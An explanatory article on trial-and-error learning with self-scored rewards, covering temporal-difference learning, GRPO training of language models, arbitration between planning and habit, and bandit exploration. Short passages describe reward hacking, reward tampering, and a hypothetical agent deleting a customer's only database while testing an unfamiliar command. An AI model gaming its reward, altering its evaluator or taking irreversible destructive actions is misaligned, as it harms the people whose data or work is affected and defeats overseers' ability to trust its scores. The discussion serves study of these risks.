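# Trial-and-error learning under low confidence, scored by an agent's own evaluator

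## What is an agent doing when it learns from its own evaluation?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The agent may be an animal, a robot or a computer program. It acts, receives a score for the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. This differs from learning by example, where a teacher supplies the correct answer for each case. The theory developed from work on games, robots and animal behaviour. In the 2020s developers also began using it to train large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

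The score usually comes from outside the agent. A player wins under the rules of a game, an experimenter gives an animal juice, or a person marks one answer as better than another. But an agent can also produce the score itself. A thirsty animal doesn't need to be told that water is good, and a developer can set a language model to grade its own essays. Self-scoring matters most when nobody is available to check the results, and when the agent can't predict well what its actions will do and so has to find out mainly by trying them.

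### The loop

Learning of this kind runs through four steps:

1. The agent predicts what an action will do and estimates how sure that prediction is.
2. If it is unsure, it tries the action and observes what happens.
3. An internal evaluator, meaning the part of the agent that produces a score without human feedback or an outside check, rates the outcome.
4. The agent updates its estimates, or its rule for choosing actions, so that high-scoring actions become likelier.

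A robot facing an unfamiliar door might estimate a 55% chance that pushing will open it. It pushes, the door stays shut, its evaluator returns a zero, and the robot becomes less likely to push doors of that type. Few real systems have a separate part for each of these four steps. Language-model training often skips the confidence estimate, and the model produces trial answers to every training question regardless of its confidence.

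The confidence estimate in step 1 is also hard to get right. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, recorded four language models working through tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Pooling all stages of a run also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run.

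### Ignorance and chance

Whether a trial can teach an agent anything depends on why the agent is unsure. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a coin and a Swahili word. Nobody can say whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and studying the coin further won't help. A person guessing whether "kichwa" means head or tail may feel equally unsure, but can look it up in a dictionary (it means head). Uncertainty from chance is called aleatoric, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge is called epistemic. For a language model, according to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), more training data or a few worked examples in the prompt can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but nothing will improve a 50% forecast for a fair coin.

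A single probability does not show whether uncertainty comes from chance or from ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow an example from Kull and Flach about two weather forecasters. One has ample records and knows that rain falls on half of all days like this one, while the other puts the chance of rain at 20% based on little data. Only the 20% forecast would improve much with more observations. An agent that mistakes chance for ignorance could keep pulling a slot machine's lever in a futile attempt to learn what comes next.

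However, the boundary between chance and missing information can move. Two groups of data points may overlap when a learner measures one feature and separate cleanly once it measures another. A robot whose wheels seem to slip at random may lack a sensor for wet floors. With language-model agents, some of the uncertainty comes from unreliable tools and changing surroundings, and Lin and colleagues point out that introspection on the model cannot estimate that part.

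### States, rewards and values

Jensen (2023) defines the standard terms in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*. A state is the situation the agent is in, and an action is something it can do there. The policy is the rule, often a neural network, that the agent uses to pick actions. After each action, the agent enters a new state and receives a reward, a number it learns from. The usual simplifying assumption is that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

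The value of a state is the total future reward the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. An action with a negative reward, such as paying a road toll, may still lead to a state of high value. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Jensen interprets this factor in three ways: the agent may care more about the near future, the task may have a fixed chance of 1 − γ of ending at each step, or discounting may be a way to make learning less noisy. The last interpretation best fits the common practice of testing trained agents without a discount.

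An agent has to learn these values from experience, and temporal-difference learning is the classic way to do it. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it adjusts its estimate V(s) as follows:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here α is the step size, which sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the agent's estimate after one more step and its estimate before that step.

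In a chain of three states, an agent goes from A to B, from B to C, and from C to the end, where it receives a reward of 1. The other moves give no reward. With a discount of 0.9, the true values are 1 for C, 0.9 for B, and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for A. Every estimate starts at 0, and the step size is 0.5. On the first run, the estimates for A and B don't change, because those moves give no reward and lead to states whose estimates are still 0. At C, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, since the end of the task has value 0 by definition, and C's estimate rises by half of that, from 0 to 0.5. On the second run, B's estimate rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225, because C's estimate is now 0.5.

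| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After run 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The effect of the reward moves back one state per run. Jensen notes that Schultz and colleagues found a similar backward shift in 1997 when they recorded dopamine neurons, which is one reason neuroscientists took up the theory.

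The method can update an estimate before the final outcome is known. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, describes a driver who leaves work expecting a 30-minute trip. After 25 minutes the driver is still stuck in traffic and expects another 25. A method that learns only from completed trips can't update the estimate until the driver gets home, whereas temporal-difference learning immediately shifts it from 30 toward 50. The drawback is that the agent corrects one guess with another. The reward r is the only term in the update that does not come from the agent's own value estimates. If the 1 at the end of the chain came from an evaluator that mistook a failure for a success, the arithmetic would be the same, and the estimate for A would still climb toward 0.81.

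### Computing consequences or storing results

An agent cannot choose an action from state values alone, because it also needs to know which state each action leads to. In model-based control, the agent uses a world model, a learned predictor of what follows from an action, to compute the consequences of its possible actions and choose between them. In model-free control, the agent stores a value for each action in each state, learned from past outcomes, and picks the action with the highest value without predicting what will follow.

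Jensen compared model-based and model-free agents in a simulated grid where the reward was 50 for reaching the goal, −100 for stepping off a cliff and −1 for every other move. The model-based agent needed less experience to find a good route but much more computing time per attempt. When the goal moved after 40 attempts in another run, the model-based agent adapted quickly once it had the new rewards, but an agent that relied on its stored values could not. Model-free control therefore suits an agent whose predictions are poor, if it can make many trials. Researchers think that animals shift between the two partly according to how uncertain they are.

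### How the loop trains a language model

For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the model itself is the policy. A complete answer is one rollout, that is, one full attempt at the task. The number of possible answers is far too large for a table of action values, so developers mostly use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network directly. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, give the basic form of the gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters θ:

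∇J(θ) = E[ Σ ∇ log π(a|s) · (R − b) ]

Here J is the expected reward, π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, R is the reward that followed, and b is a baseline. The update makes the action more likely if R is above b and less likely if R is below it. The baseline doesn't change the average direction of the update, but it makes individual updates vary much less.

Earlier methods obtained the baseline from a critic, a second network of about the same size as the model, trained to predict reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper way called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model answers the same question several times, something scores each answer, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. The advantage of answer i is

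Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a model that gives 31 wrong answers and one correct answer to a hard question. With a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the mean is 1/32 and the standard deviation is about 0.17. The correct answer has an advantage of about 5.6, and each wrong answer about −0.18. Training makes every token of the correct answer more likely, including its reasoning steps, and makes the wrong answers slightly less likely. If all 32 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is why, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, the usefulness of the estimate depends on the size of the group and the diversity of its rewards. The full method also limits how far a single update can move the model and penalises drift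 from a reference copy.

This procedure is powerful when the scores are reliable. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) trained a model for 10,400 steps with 16 answers per question. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward came from simple rules, mainly whether the final answer matched the known one.

### Where the score comes from

The GRPO formula does not depend on where the rewards come from. One common source is human preference. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices and then use it to score new answers. Another source is an outside check, such as an answer key for mathematics or a compiler and a set of test cases for code. The third is the agent's internal evaluator.

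DeepSeek-AI used outside checks for reasoning tasks. It avoided neural reward models there because it had found them open to reward hacking (getting a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure) in large-scale training. The company did use reward models for general questions, which have no answer key, but it limited the preference-based reward to the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 training steps because of the risk of reward hacking.

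These sources overlap more than their labels suggest. The reward model for helpfulness in that project was meant to capture human preferences, but its 66,000 comparisons came from DeepSeek-V3, a close relative of the model in training, which judged each pair of answers four times. In Constitutional AI, a method by Bai and colleagues described by Liu and colleagues, people write a list of principles and an AI system gives the feedback on harmful outputs. In any such arrangement, it is useful to ask whether the score adds information that the agent's own judgement lacks.

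Internal evaluators come in four kinds, two of which are built-in reward functions and learned critics. A built-in reward function is a fixed rule that turns what the agent senses into a number, such as a robot's rule that a fuller battery is better or an animal's response to food. A learned critic is a network that uses past experience to estimate how well things will go. It normally predicts a reward that comes from elsewhere, and it becomes an internal evaluator when its prediction replaces that reward.

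The model's confidence can also serve as the score. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) divides such rewards into those based on the model's certainty about a single output and those based on agreement among several attempts, such as a majority vote. The formulas vary, but all rely on the assumption that confidence or agreement correlates with correctness. The fourth kind of score is a written self-grade, in which the model reads its own answer and writes a verdict that the training program converts into a reward.

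These four differ in how much they depend on the outside world. A battery sensor can be faulty, but an empty battery will normally register as empty whatever the robot predicted. A language model can compute its confidence, or grade itself, without checking any facts. Suppose 20 of the 31 wrong answers in the earlier example agree with each other. A majority-vote reward gives those 20 a score of 1 and the other 12, including the correct one, a score of 0. The advantages are now about 0.77 for the popular wrong answer and −1.29 for the correct one, so the same training procedure that had strongly favoured the correct answer now makes it less likely.

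### Harmful trials and wrong lessons

A trial can do harm even when the evaluator works perfectly. In Jensen's grid, agents that chose a random action 10% or 20% of the time performed worse than one that never did, because random moves sometimes took them over the cliff. A simulated agent can start again after a fall, but an animal often cannot. A software agent might run an unfamiliar command to see what it does and delete a customer's only database. Its evaluator may score that outcome correctly, and the agent may never repeat the mistake, but neither restores the data.

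An agent can learn the wrong lessons from a wrong score even when every trial is harmless. For example, if a language model practises mathematics in a sealed environment and its evaluator rewards wrong answers, training will make wrong answers more common. Choosing trials more cautiously does not help with this, but an outside check on the score does. Harm from the trials themselves is a separate problem. The agent can address it by holding back or asking a person first, but a better evaluator does not make a dangerous experiment safe.

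The two problems can also make each other worse. An evaluator that fails to detect some type of damage will not penalize the actions that cause it, and the policy may learn to take them more often. Standard theory treats the reward as external to the agent and beyond its power to change at will, even when the agent's own body computes it. If an agent's actions can alter its evaluator, that assumption fails, and the agent may be able to engage in reward tampering, which means acting on the process that produces the reward.

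## When should an agent stop trusting its model of the world?

An agent with both a world model and stored action values can estimate an action's value by planning with the model or by looking up the stored value. When the two estimates disagree, the agent should compare how accurate each is likely to be. It shouldn't fall back on the stored values just because the model seems inaccurate, since they may be even less accurate.

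Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005) that the brain compares the uncertainty of its model-based and model-free value estimates and uses the more certain one. Much of the later work on this question, in people and machines, builds on or challenges their theory.

### Two controllers

The theory has two controllers working in parallel. The model-based "tree-search" controller computes an action's value by tracing its possible consequences through a branching tree, while the model-free "caching" controller looks up a stored value. Daw and colleagues link tree search to the prefrontal cortex and caching to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives signals from dopamine neurons.

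A decision then takes four steps:

1. Each controller estimates the value of every available action. In this theory, value is the probability that the action will eventually lead to a reward.
2. Each controller also estimates how uncertain that value is, expressed as a variance.
3. For each action, the controller with the lower variance supplies the value.
4. The agent picks an action at random, with odds that favour high values. The probability of choosing action a is proportional to e^(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is the winning value and β sets how strongly the agent prefers the best action.

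The variance measures only epistemic uncertainty, so a controller that knows a lever pays out exactly half the time has almost none.

Both controllers are uncertain because they start without experience of the task and must allow for the possibility that it will change. Old experience therefore gradually loses its relevance, and the variance never falls to zero. The tree-search controller is also inaccurate because searching a large tree takes time and memory, so a real brain has to skip some branches. Daw and colleagues treat this inaccuracy as noise that accumulates with every step of the search.

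The cache avoids this noise because it only looks up a stored number. But it learns slowly, because temporal-difference updates carry the effect of a reward back only one state per run, as in the earlier three-state chain. With the tree-search controller, one new experience immediately affects the computed values of all the states that lead to it.

### Why overtrained rats keep pressing

The theory was meant to explain a puzzling set of experiments with rats. In a typical experiment, researchers train hungry rats to press a lever that delivers a food pellet, then enter the food tray to collect it. Next they make the food less attractive, either by letting the rats fill up on it or by pairing it with illness. Finally they give the rats access to the lever again but deliver no food, so the rats can't learn anything new about what pressing brings.

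A rat should now press the lever less if it plans, because its model connects the lever to food it no longer wants. If it relies on a stored value instead, it should keep pressing, because that value doesn't include which food produced it and won't change until the rat presses the lever and experiences the bad outcome.

The rats showed both patterns. After moderate training, they pressed less once the food had lost its value, but after extensive training they kept pressing. Rats with damage to the dopamine supply of the dorsolateral striatum learned the task fairly normally but stayed sensitive to the food's value however long they trained. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex made even moderately trained rats insensitive to that value. Each controller seems able to take over when the other is damaged.

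Daw and colleagues attribute the effect of overtraining to noise in the search. With enough experience, both controllers have learned the task well. But valuing the lever press takes an extra step of search, and the noise from that step eventually makes the tree-search controller's estimate less certain than the cached one.

The same reasoning accounts for two exceptions. Entering the food tray, which is only one step from the reward, remained sensitive to the food's value even after extensive training. This evidence is weaker because the effect was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled three groups of rats. Lever pressing also stayed sensitive when rats had learned two actions for two different foods. Their experience was spread over more states and actions, and the cache, which uses data less efficiently, never caught up with the model.

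### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They show the value of pressing the lever according to each controller, with the variance in brackets.

| Situation | Tree search | Cache | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 rewards | 0.65 (0.020) | 0.40 (0.035) | 0.65, from tree search |
| After 100 rewards | 0.80 (0.010) | 0.78 (0.006) | 0.78, from the cache |
| After 100 rewards, food then devalued | 0.10 (0.010) | 0.78 (0.006) | 0.78, from the cache |
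| In an unfamiliar cage | 0.50 (0.040) | 0.60 (0.060) | 0.50, from tree search |

Suppose the rat's only alternative is to groom itself, with a value of 0.2, and β is 5. After the devaluation, the cache's value of 0.78 gives a 95% chance of pressing. The tree-search value of 0.10 would have given 38%. The rat's model gives the right value, but the rule uses the cached one because its variance is lower, and spoiling the food doesn't by itself raise that variance.

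The model is least reliable in the unfamiliar cage, where its variance is four times as high as after 100 rewards. The agent should still use it, because the stored value is even less reliable. Low confidence in a model justifies falling back on stored values only if they are more reliable. If both are poor, the agent may do better to gather information or ask for help.

In all of the simulations by Daw and colleagues, the model-based controller was more confident than the model-free one early in training, even though both started with equal uncertainty, so planning came before habit. This reverses a common picture of learning, in which an agent begins with blind trial and error and plans only after it has gradually built a model. The model-based controller had the early advantage because it gets more out of each piece of experience, which matters most when experience is scarce. For the same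 reason, they predict that unexpected changes in a task should push an animal back toward planning.

There are limits to how far this result generalizes. The simulated tasks had only a handful of states, and a model of a city street is much harder to learn than a model of a lever and a food tray. The aim was also to explain a qualitative pattern rather than fit the data closely.

The rule also depends on the reward being scored correctly. A cache's variance shows how consistent its evidence is, and an evaluator that makes the same mistake every time produces consistent evidence. If a robot's internal evaluator scored every dropped cup as a successful delivery, the action that led to the drop would soon have a high stored value with low variance. The rule would then favour that value over a model that correctly predicted a broken cup.

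### Running errors as a cheap substitute

Keeping a full probability distribution for every action is laborious, which could defeat the purpose of a fallback meant to save effort. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019) describes a less demanding method, introduced by Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty in 2014, that keeps a running record of each system's recent prediction errors. For the model-free system, these are reward prediction errors, the gaps between expected and actual reward. For the model-based system, they are state prediction errors, which are large when an action leads to a state that was unlikely under the model. A system with small recent errors counts as reliable.

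Lee and colleagues found that activity in a region on the side of the prefrontal cortex tracked the reliability of both systems. According to Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, the 2005 rule uses one system's value for each action, while Lee and colleagues' method blends the two values, weighted by each system's average reliability. That method also includes a built-in bias toward model-free control to account for the effort of planning.

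The shortcut is flawed because running errors mix up chance and ignorance. Suppose the state prediction error is one minus the probability that the model gave to the state that actually followed. If an action leads to one state 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, a model with exactly these odds still has an average error of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the odds are even, a perfect model has an average error of 0.5. By this measure the second model looks much less reliable, even though both models' probabilities are exactly right.

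Kim and colleagues used these odds in an experiment with 24 adults, 22 of them in a brain scanner. On each trial, participants made two choices in a row to win a coloured token. Each colour's cash value changed from trial to trial and appeared on the screen at the start, so a participant who planned could aim for the most valuable token. In some blocks of trials, each choice led to its more likely destination 90% of the time, and in others the odds were even. The second choice offered either two or four options.

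People generally relied more on model-based control when the task was more complex, contrary to the study's prediction that the four-option condition would overwhelm planning and push them toward stored values. Uncertain transitions pushed them toward model-free control. When uncertainty and complexity were both high, the added complexity no longer encouraged planning, and people returned to model-free control.

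The evidence for this return to model-free control is indirect. Kim and colleagues compared 117 versions of a mathematical model of the participants' choices and inferred the return from the weights in the version that fitted best. The interaction between uncertainty and complexity in those weights was modest (p = 0.039). A more direct measure, though still only a proxy for planning, is the share of trials on which participants made the choice an ideal planner would have made. It also showed strong effects of uncertainty and of its interaction with complexity.

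It is also unclear whether the participants stopped planning because they distrusted their model or because planning had become less useful. With even odds, nobody can reach a chosen destination more than half the time, so falling back on stored values might be sensible even for someone who understands the task perfectly.

### The cost of planning

That second possibility is close to the rival account that Kool and colleagues defend. They argue that the brain plans when the extra reward justifies the time and mental resources involved, which a person could use for something else. In one experiment they review, people who had to hold numbers in memory during a decision task showed almost no sign of model-based control.

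Their main evidence comes from changing the stakes. In a widely used two-step decision task, they found no significant correlation between how much participants planned (their degree of model-based control) and how much reward they earned (r = 0.10, 197 participants). They then designed a version in which planning does increase reward, and there the correlation was 0.55 among 184 participants. Finally, they multiplied the rewards by five on randomly chosen trials and told participants at the start of each trial whether the stakes were high. People planned more on high-stakes trials in the new task, but not in the original one.

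A rule based only on uncertainty can't explain this, because multiplying a reward by five doesn't make either system's predictions more accurate and so shouldn't change which one the agent uses. A rule that weighs the extra reward from planning against the mental effort it takes does. Suppose planning in the new task earns one extra point per trial at normal stakes, and the effort is equivalent to losing two points. Planning isn't worthwhile until the stakes rise and the gain becomes five points. In the original task, planning earns no extra points even at the higher stakes, so it still isn't worth the effort.

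Kool and colleagues describe a version of the idea by Keramati and colleagues, in which the penalty for planning is the reward the agent could have earned by acting during that time. In another version, by Pezzulo and colleagues, the agent plans when the expected value of the information exceeds a fixed threshold. Both lead to a regress, because working out whether a computation is worthwhile is itself a computation. Kool and colleagues suggest that the brain avoids this by learning from experience how much reward each way of deciding tends to bring, with the penalty for planning already subtracted.

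The two accounts can be combined. Uncertainty affects how much reward planning is likely to add, and the effort planning takes determines whether that gain is worthwhile. The stakes experiments are good evidence that effort matters, but they don't show that the model's reliability is irrelevant. An agent with a very poor model gains nothing from planning, however high the stakes.

### How model errors compound

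Misplaced trust in a world model does more damage when an agent learns from the model's predictions. In Dyna, a design Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, the model generates simulated experience and a model-free learner trains on it. This reduces the number of real trials needed, which is useful because they are slow and sometimes dangerous. But a bad prediction becomes training data and changes the policy, so it can affect later decisions too.

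Errors also build up when a model predicts many steps ahead, because each prediction starts from the one before. If a model is right 95% of the time at each step, and one mistake throws off the rest of the sequence, the chance that all n steps are right is 0.95ⁿ, which is 77% for 5 steps and 36% for 20. Even at 99% per step, the chance falls to 37% after 100 steps. In practice, some errors are too small to matter, while others lead the model into situations unlike its training data, where its next predictions are even worse.

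Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, worked out what this means for learning. They proved a guarantee of the form

η[π] ≥ η̂[π] − C

where η[π] is the total reward that policy π earns in the real environment, η̂[π] is what it earns in the model, and C is an allowance for error. If a change to the policy improves its results in the model by more than C, it must also improve them in reality. The trouble is the size of C, which grows with 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.99, no reward exceeds 1, and the policy hasn't changed since the model was trained. With a model error of just 0.01, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, C comes to 198. No policy can earn more than 100 in total, so the guarantee is useless.

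Janner and colleagues keep the simulations short so that they stay close to reality. In model-based policy optimisation, the agent picks a state that it has actually visited, simulates k steps from there with its model, and trains on the results. Repeating this many times still gives it plenty of simulated data. The first version of their guarantee for this method is strongest at k = 0, which means not using the model at all. That version makes a very pessimistic assumption about how much accuracy a model loses when the policy changes. When Janner and colleagues measured this loss, they found that it was smaller for models trained on more data, and a revised guarantee supports short simulations if the model's error is low enough.

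The method worked well in simulated robot tasks. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it performed as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic, a leading model-free method, did after 3 million. On a one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 as training went on, although single-step rollouts gave much of the same benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were fairly accurate but gave worse results than short ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning.

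Lengthening the rollouts over time assumes that a model becomes trustworthy with training. This seems to contradict the finding that model-based control is most useful early on. *Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2020) points out that people want models most when data is scarce, which is when a neural network is most likely to be wrong. I think the difference comes from the kind of model. The simulated rats had a few states to learn and carefully tracked their uncertainty, while a large neural network can fit a small data set closely and still predict badly outside it.

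### Trusting the model only where its parts agree

A model's accuracy varies from place to place. For example, the model may predict well on flat ground, where the agent has spent most of its time, and badly on stairs. An agent can detect this by training an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different initial weights or different samples of the data. The networks tend to agree where data is plentiful and disagree where it is scarce, so their disagreement gives a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty.

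Pan and colleagues mask unreliable predictions in simulated rollouts. At each step of a batch of rollouts, their method ranks the predictions by how far one network departs from the rest and keeps only those with the least disagreement. For ten-step rollouts, it keeps about 45% of predictions at the first step and 5% at the last. The method matched the best model-free results with about a fifth of the real experience. It did about as well as model-based policy optimisation with single-step rollouts, but better with rollouts of 4 to 10 steps, where the older method's performance fell rapidly, and in tests with random noise added to the robot's actions. In the harder noisy tasks, though, long rollouts hurt the masked method too.

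Ranking keeps the same share of predictions even when the whole batch is bad. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele et al., 2024) uses a threshold instead, and stops each rollout as soon as disagreement exceeds it. This method learned faster than both earlier ones on most of the simulated robots, and replacing the threshold with ranking made it substantially worse. Setting the threshold too low also destabilised learning, probably because the policy trained on too narrow a range of situations.

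The threshold adjusts automatically during training and starts comparatively high. A policy can learn the basics from rough predictions, but needs precise ones to improve further once it is skilled. This fits the comparative rule from the rat studies, since the model only has to be better than what the agent already has.

*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to world models that learn from camera images. Outside the region its training data covers, such a model can produce sequences that look like experience but could never happen. The method allows for some rise in disagreement as a rollout goes on, so it flags a step only if its disagreement is unusually high for that point in the sequence. It discards the whole rollout if too many steps are flagged. In a driving simulator, the method earned an average reward of 476, against 375 for DreamerV3,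 the system it builds on. The car also drove 28% farther, but its crash intensity was 25% higher. The method also rewards the agent for exploring places where the networks disagree, so the gain can't be attributed to the filter alone.

Agreement among networks is only indirect evidence that their prediction is accurate, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

### Choosing which controller acts

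The methods above select which simulated data to learn from. Other systems, closer to the original theory, choose moment by moment whether planning or a stored policy should determine the next action. *Curious Meta-Controller* (Hafez, Weber and colleagues, 2019) bases this choice on learning progress, defined as the model's average prediction error a short while ago minus its average error now. The agent plans three steps ahead if the error has been falling and uses its model-free policy if the error has been rising.

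They tested this on simulated robot arms that learned from camera images and received a reward only when they succeeded. On a reaching task, adding the meta-controller to one model-free method raised the average reward per attempt from below 0.5 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. On a grasping task, the same combination succeeded 81% of the time, while the model-free method alone ended with an average reward below zero. As in the driving study, the system also included an exploration bonus, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from switching.

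Learning progress is also an odd measure of trust, because it shows only whether the model's error is falling, not how large the error is or whether the stored policy is worse. The agent plans with a model whose error drops from 0.9 to 0.8, though it is still very inaccurate, and sets aside one whose error rises from 0.05 to 0.06, though it is still very accurate.

The agents in *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) also compare running errors. They blend model-based and model-free values according to recent state and reward prediction errors, and lean toward model-free control when the model is unreliable. The design also includes learned responses to cues, such as avoiding areas without GPS. Four simulated agents searched a grid of 864 cells for a radio transmitter. Over 60 runs, agents that combined cue responses, model-free learning and planning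 learned fastest. But none of the comparisons used the same parts with a different rule for combining them, so the experiment provides little evidence about the rule itself.

In these simulations, agents that planned without cues started slowly because they first had to build a model. In a follow-up with a Bayesian version of the rule, *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports a shift from early exploration to later control by planning, the reverse of the shift in overtrained rats. Both shifts are consistent with using whichever estimate is more reliable at the time. A rat can learn what a lever does in a few presses, but an agent in a large unknown space may need many trials before its model is reliable enough to use.

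## How does an uncertain agent choose what to try?

An agent with unreliable predictions has to learn from trials, but each time it tries an unfamiliar action, it gives up the reward that its current best option would probably have brought. A greedy policy avoids that loss by always taking the action that looks best so far. This is sensible for the agent's last choice, but earlier on, the agent can settle permanently on a worse action because that action happened to do well in the first few trials.

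*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent with three actions that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The agent doesn't know these rates and starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each. Suppose it tries the third action twice and succeeds both times. Its estimate for that action rises to 0.75 while the other two stay at 0.5, so it picks the third action again. Further experience pulls the estimate down toward the true rate of 0.7, but that is still above 0.5, so the agent will probably keep choosing the worst action and never learn that the other two are better.

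### Regret

Researchers call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after a slot machine with several levers. They measure performance by regret, the reward an agent can expect to lose by not choosing the best action every time. After n choices,

regret = Σ Δₐ · E[Tₐ(n)]

Here Δₐ is the gap between the average reward of the best action and that of action a, and E[Tₐ(n)] is the expected number of times the agent chooses a. The agent stuck on the 70% action loses an average of 0.2 successes per choice, or 200 over 1,000 choices.

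An agent can avoid getting stuck on an inferior action by choosing at random some of the time, say on 10% of its choices. But it keeps choosing at random even after it knows which action is best, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of choices, n. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of n, which is far slower than growth in proportion to n. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer proved in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002) that a simple rule achieves logarithmic growth.

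### Upper confidence bounds

The rule gives every action a score and picks the highest:

score(a) = x̄ₐ + √(2 ln t / nₐ)

The first term is the average reward from action a so far. In the second, t is the total number of choices so far and nₐ is the number of times the agent has tried a. This term is large for actions with few tries. The sum of the two terms is an upper confidence bound, a value that the action's true average is very unlikely to exceed. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a given number of tries, the chance that the true average exceeds the bound is at most t⁻⁴, or one in 100 million at t = 100.

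Suppose an agent has tried option A 80 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and option B 20 times, with an average of 0.5. It scores each option as its average reward plus √(2 ln N / n), where N is the total number of tries and n is the number for that option. A scores 0.6 + √(2 ln 100 / 80) ≈ 0.94 and B scores 0.5 + √(2 ln 100 / 20) ≈ 1.18, so the agent tries B next, although A has done better so far. If B's average stays at 0.5, its score falls with each try, and after 29 more tries A is ahead again. The agent still keeps returning to B, because ln N grows slowly and raises B's score while B goes untried.

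If two options pay off 90% and 60% of the time, the proof by Auer and colleagues shows that an agent using their method would choose the worse option, on average, at most about 1,030 times in the first 100,000 choices and about 1,230 times in the first million. An agent that chooses at random a tenth of the time would pick it about 5,000 times in the first 100,000 choices and 50,000 times in the first million.

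Random exploration can still do well if the agent does less of it over time. In simulations by Auer and colleagues, a version with a well-chosen rate of decrease almost always performed best. But no single rate worked for every problem, and performance dropped quickly when the rate was wrong, whereas the upper-confidence rule has no such setting to tune.

The rule is optimistic because it treats each action as if it were about as good as the evidence allows. It works poorly when a bad trial can't be undone, so some cautious agents subtract the uncertainty term instead of adding it.

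### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each action's success rate. For each choice, it draws one random value from each distribution, picks the action with the highest draw, and updates that action's distribution with the result. An action with little data has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest draw.

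Russo and colleagues give an example in which an agent has seen 600 successes in 1,000 tries of option 1, 400 in 1,000 of option 2, and 2 in 5 of option 3. If the three draws are 0.61, 0.39 and 0.68, the agent tries option 3. The table shows how likely each rule is to pick each option next.

| Rule | Option 1 (600 of 1,000) | Option 2 (400 of 1,000) | Option 3 (2 of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
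| Greedy, but random 10% of the time | 93.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Upper confidence bound | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | 82% | about 0% | 18% |

Options 2 and 3 have the same success rate so far, but only option 3 has a real chance of being the best. Random exploration tries both equally often, whereas Thompson sampling tries each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the data.

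The method also works when there are too many options to try them all. Russo and colleagues simulated a commuter with 184,756 possible routes to work. Before each trip, the agent drew a plausible travel time for every stretch of road and took the route that would be fastest if those times were right. Because routes share roads, each trip gave it information about many routes, and it learned much faster than an agent that sometimes took a random route.

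### Bonuses for large problems

These methods need a tally or a probability distribution for each option, or at least for the parts that options share. In a video game or a robot's camera feed, the agent may see most images only once. Rewards can also be hundreds of steps apart, so the agent needs a reason to explore unfamiliar places before it has earned any reward there.

Designers usually give the agent an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The agent learns from r = e + βi, where e is the reward from the task, i is the bonus, and β sets the bonus's weight. Since the value of a state includes later rewards, the agent also learns to value states that lead to unfamiliar ones. Designers have computed the bonus in several ways.

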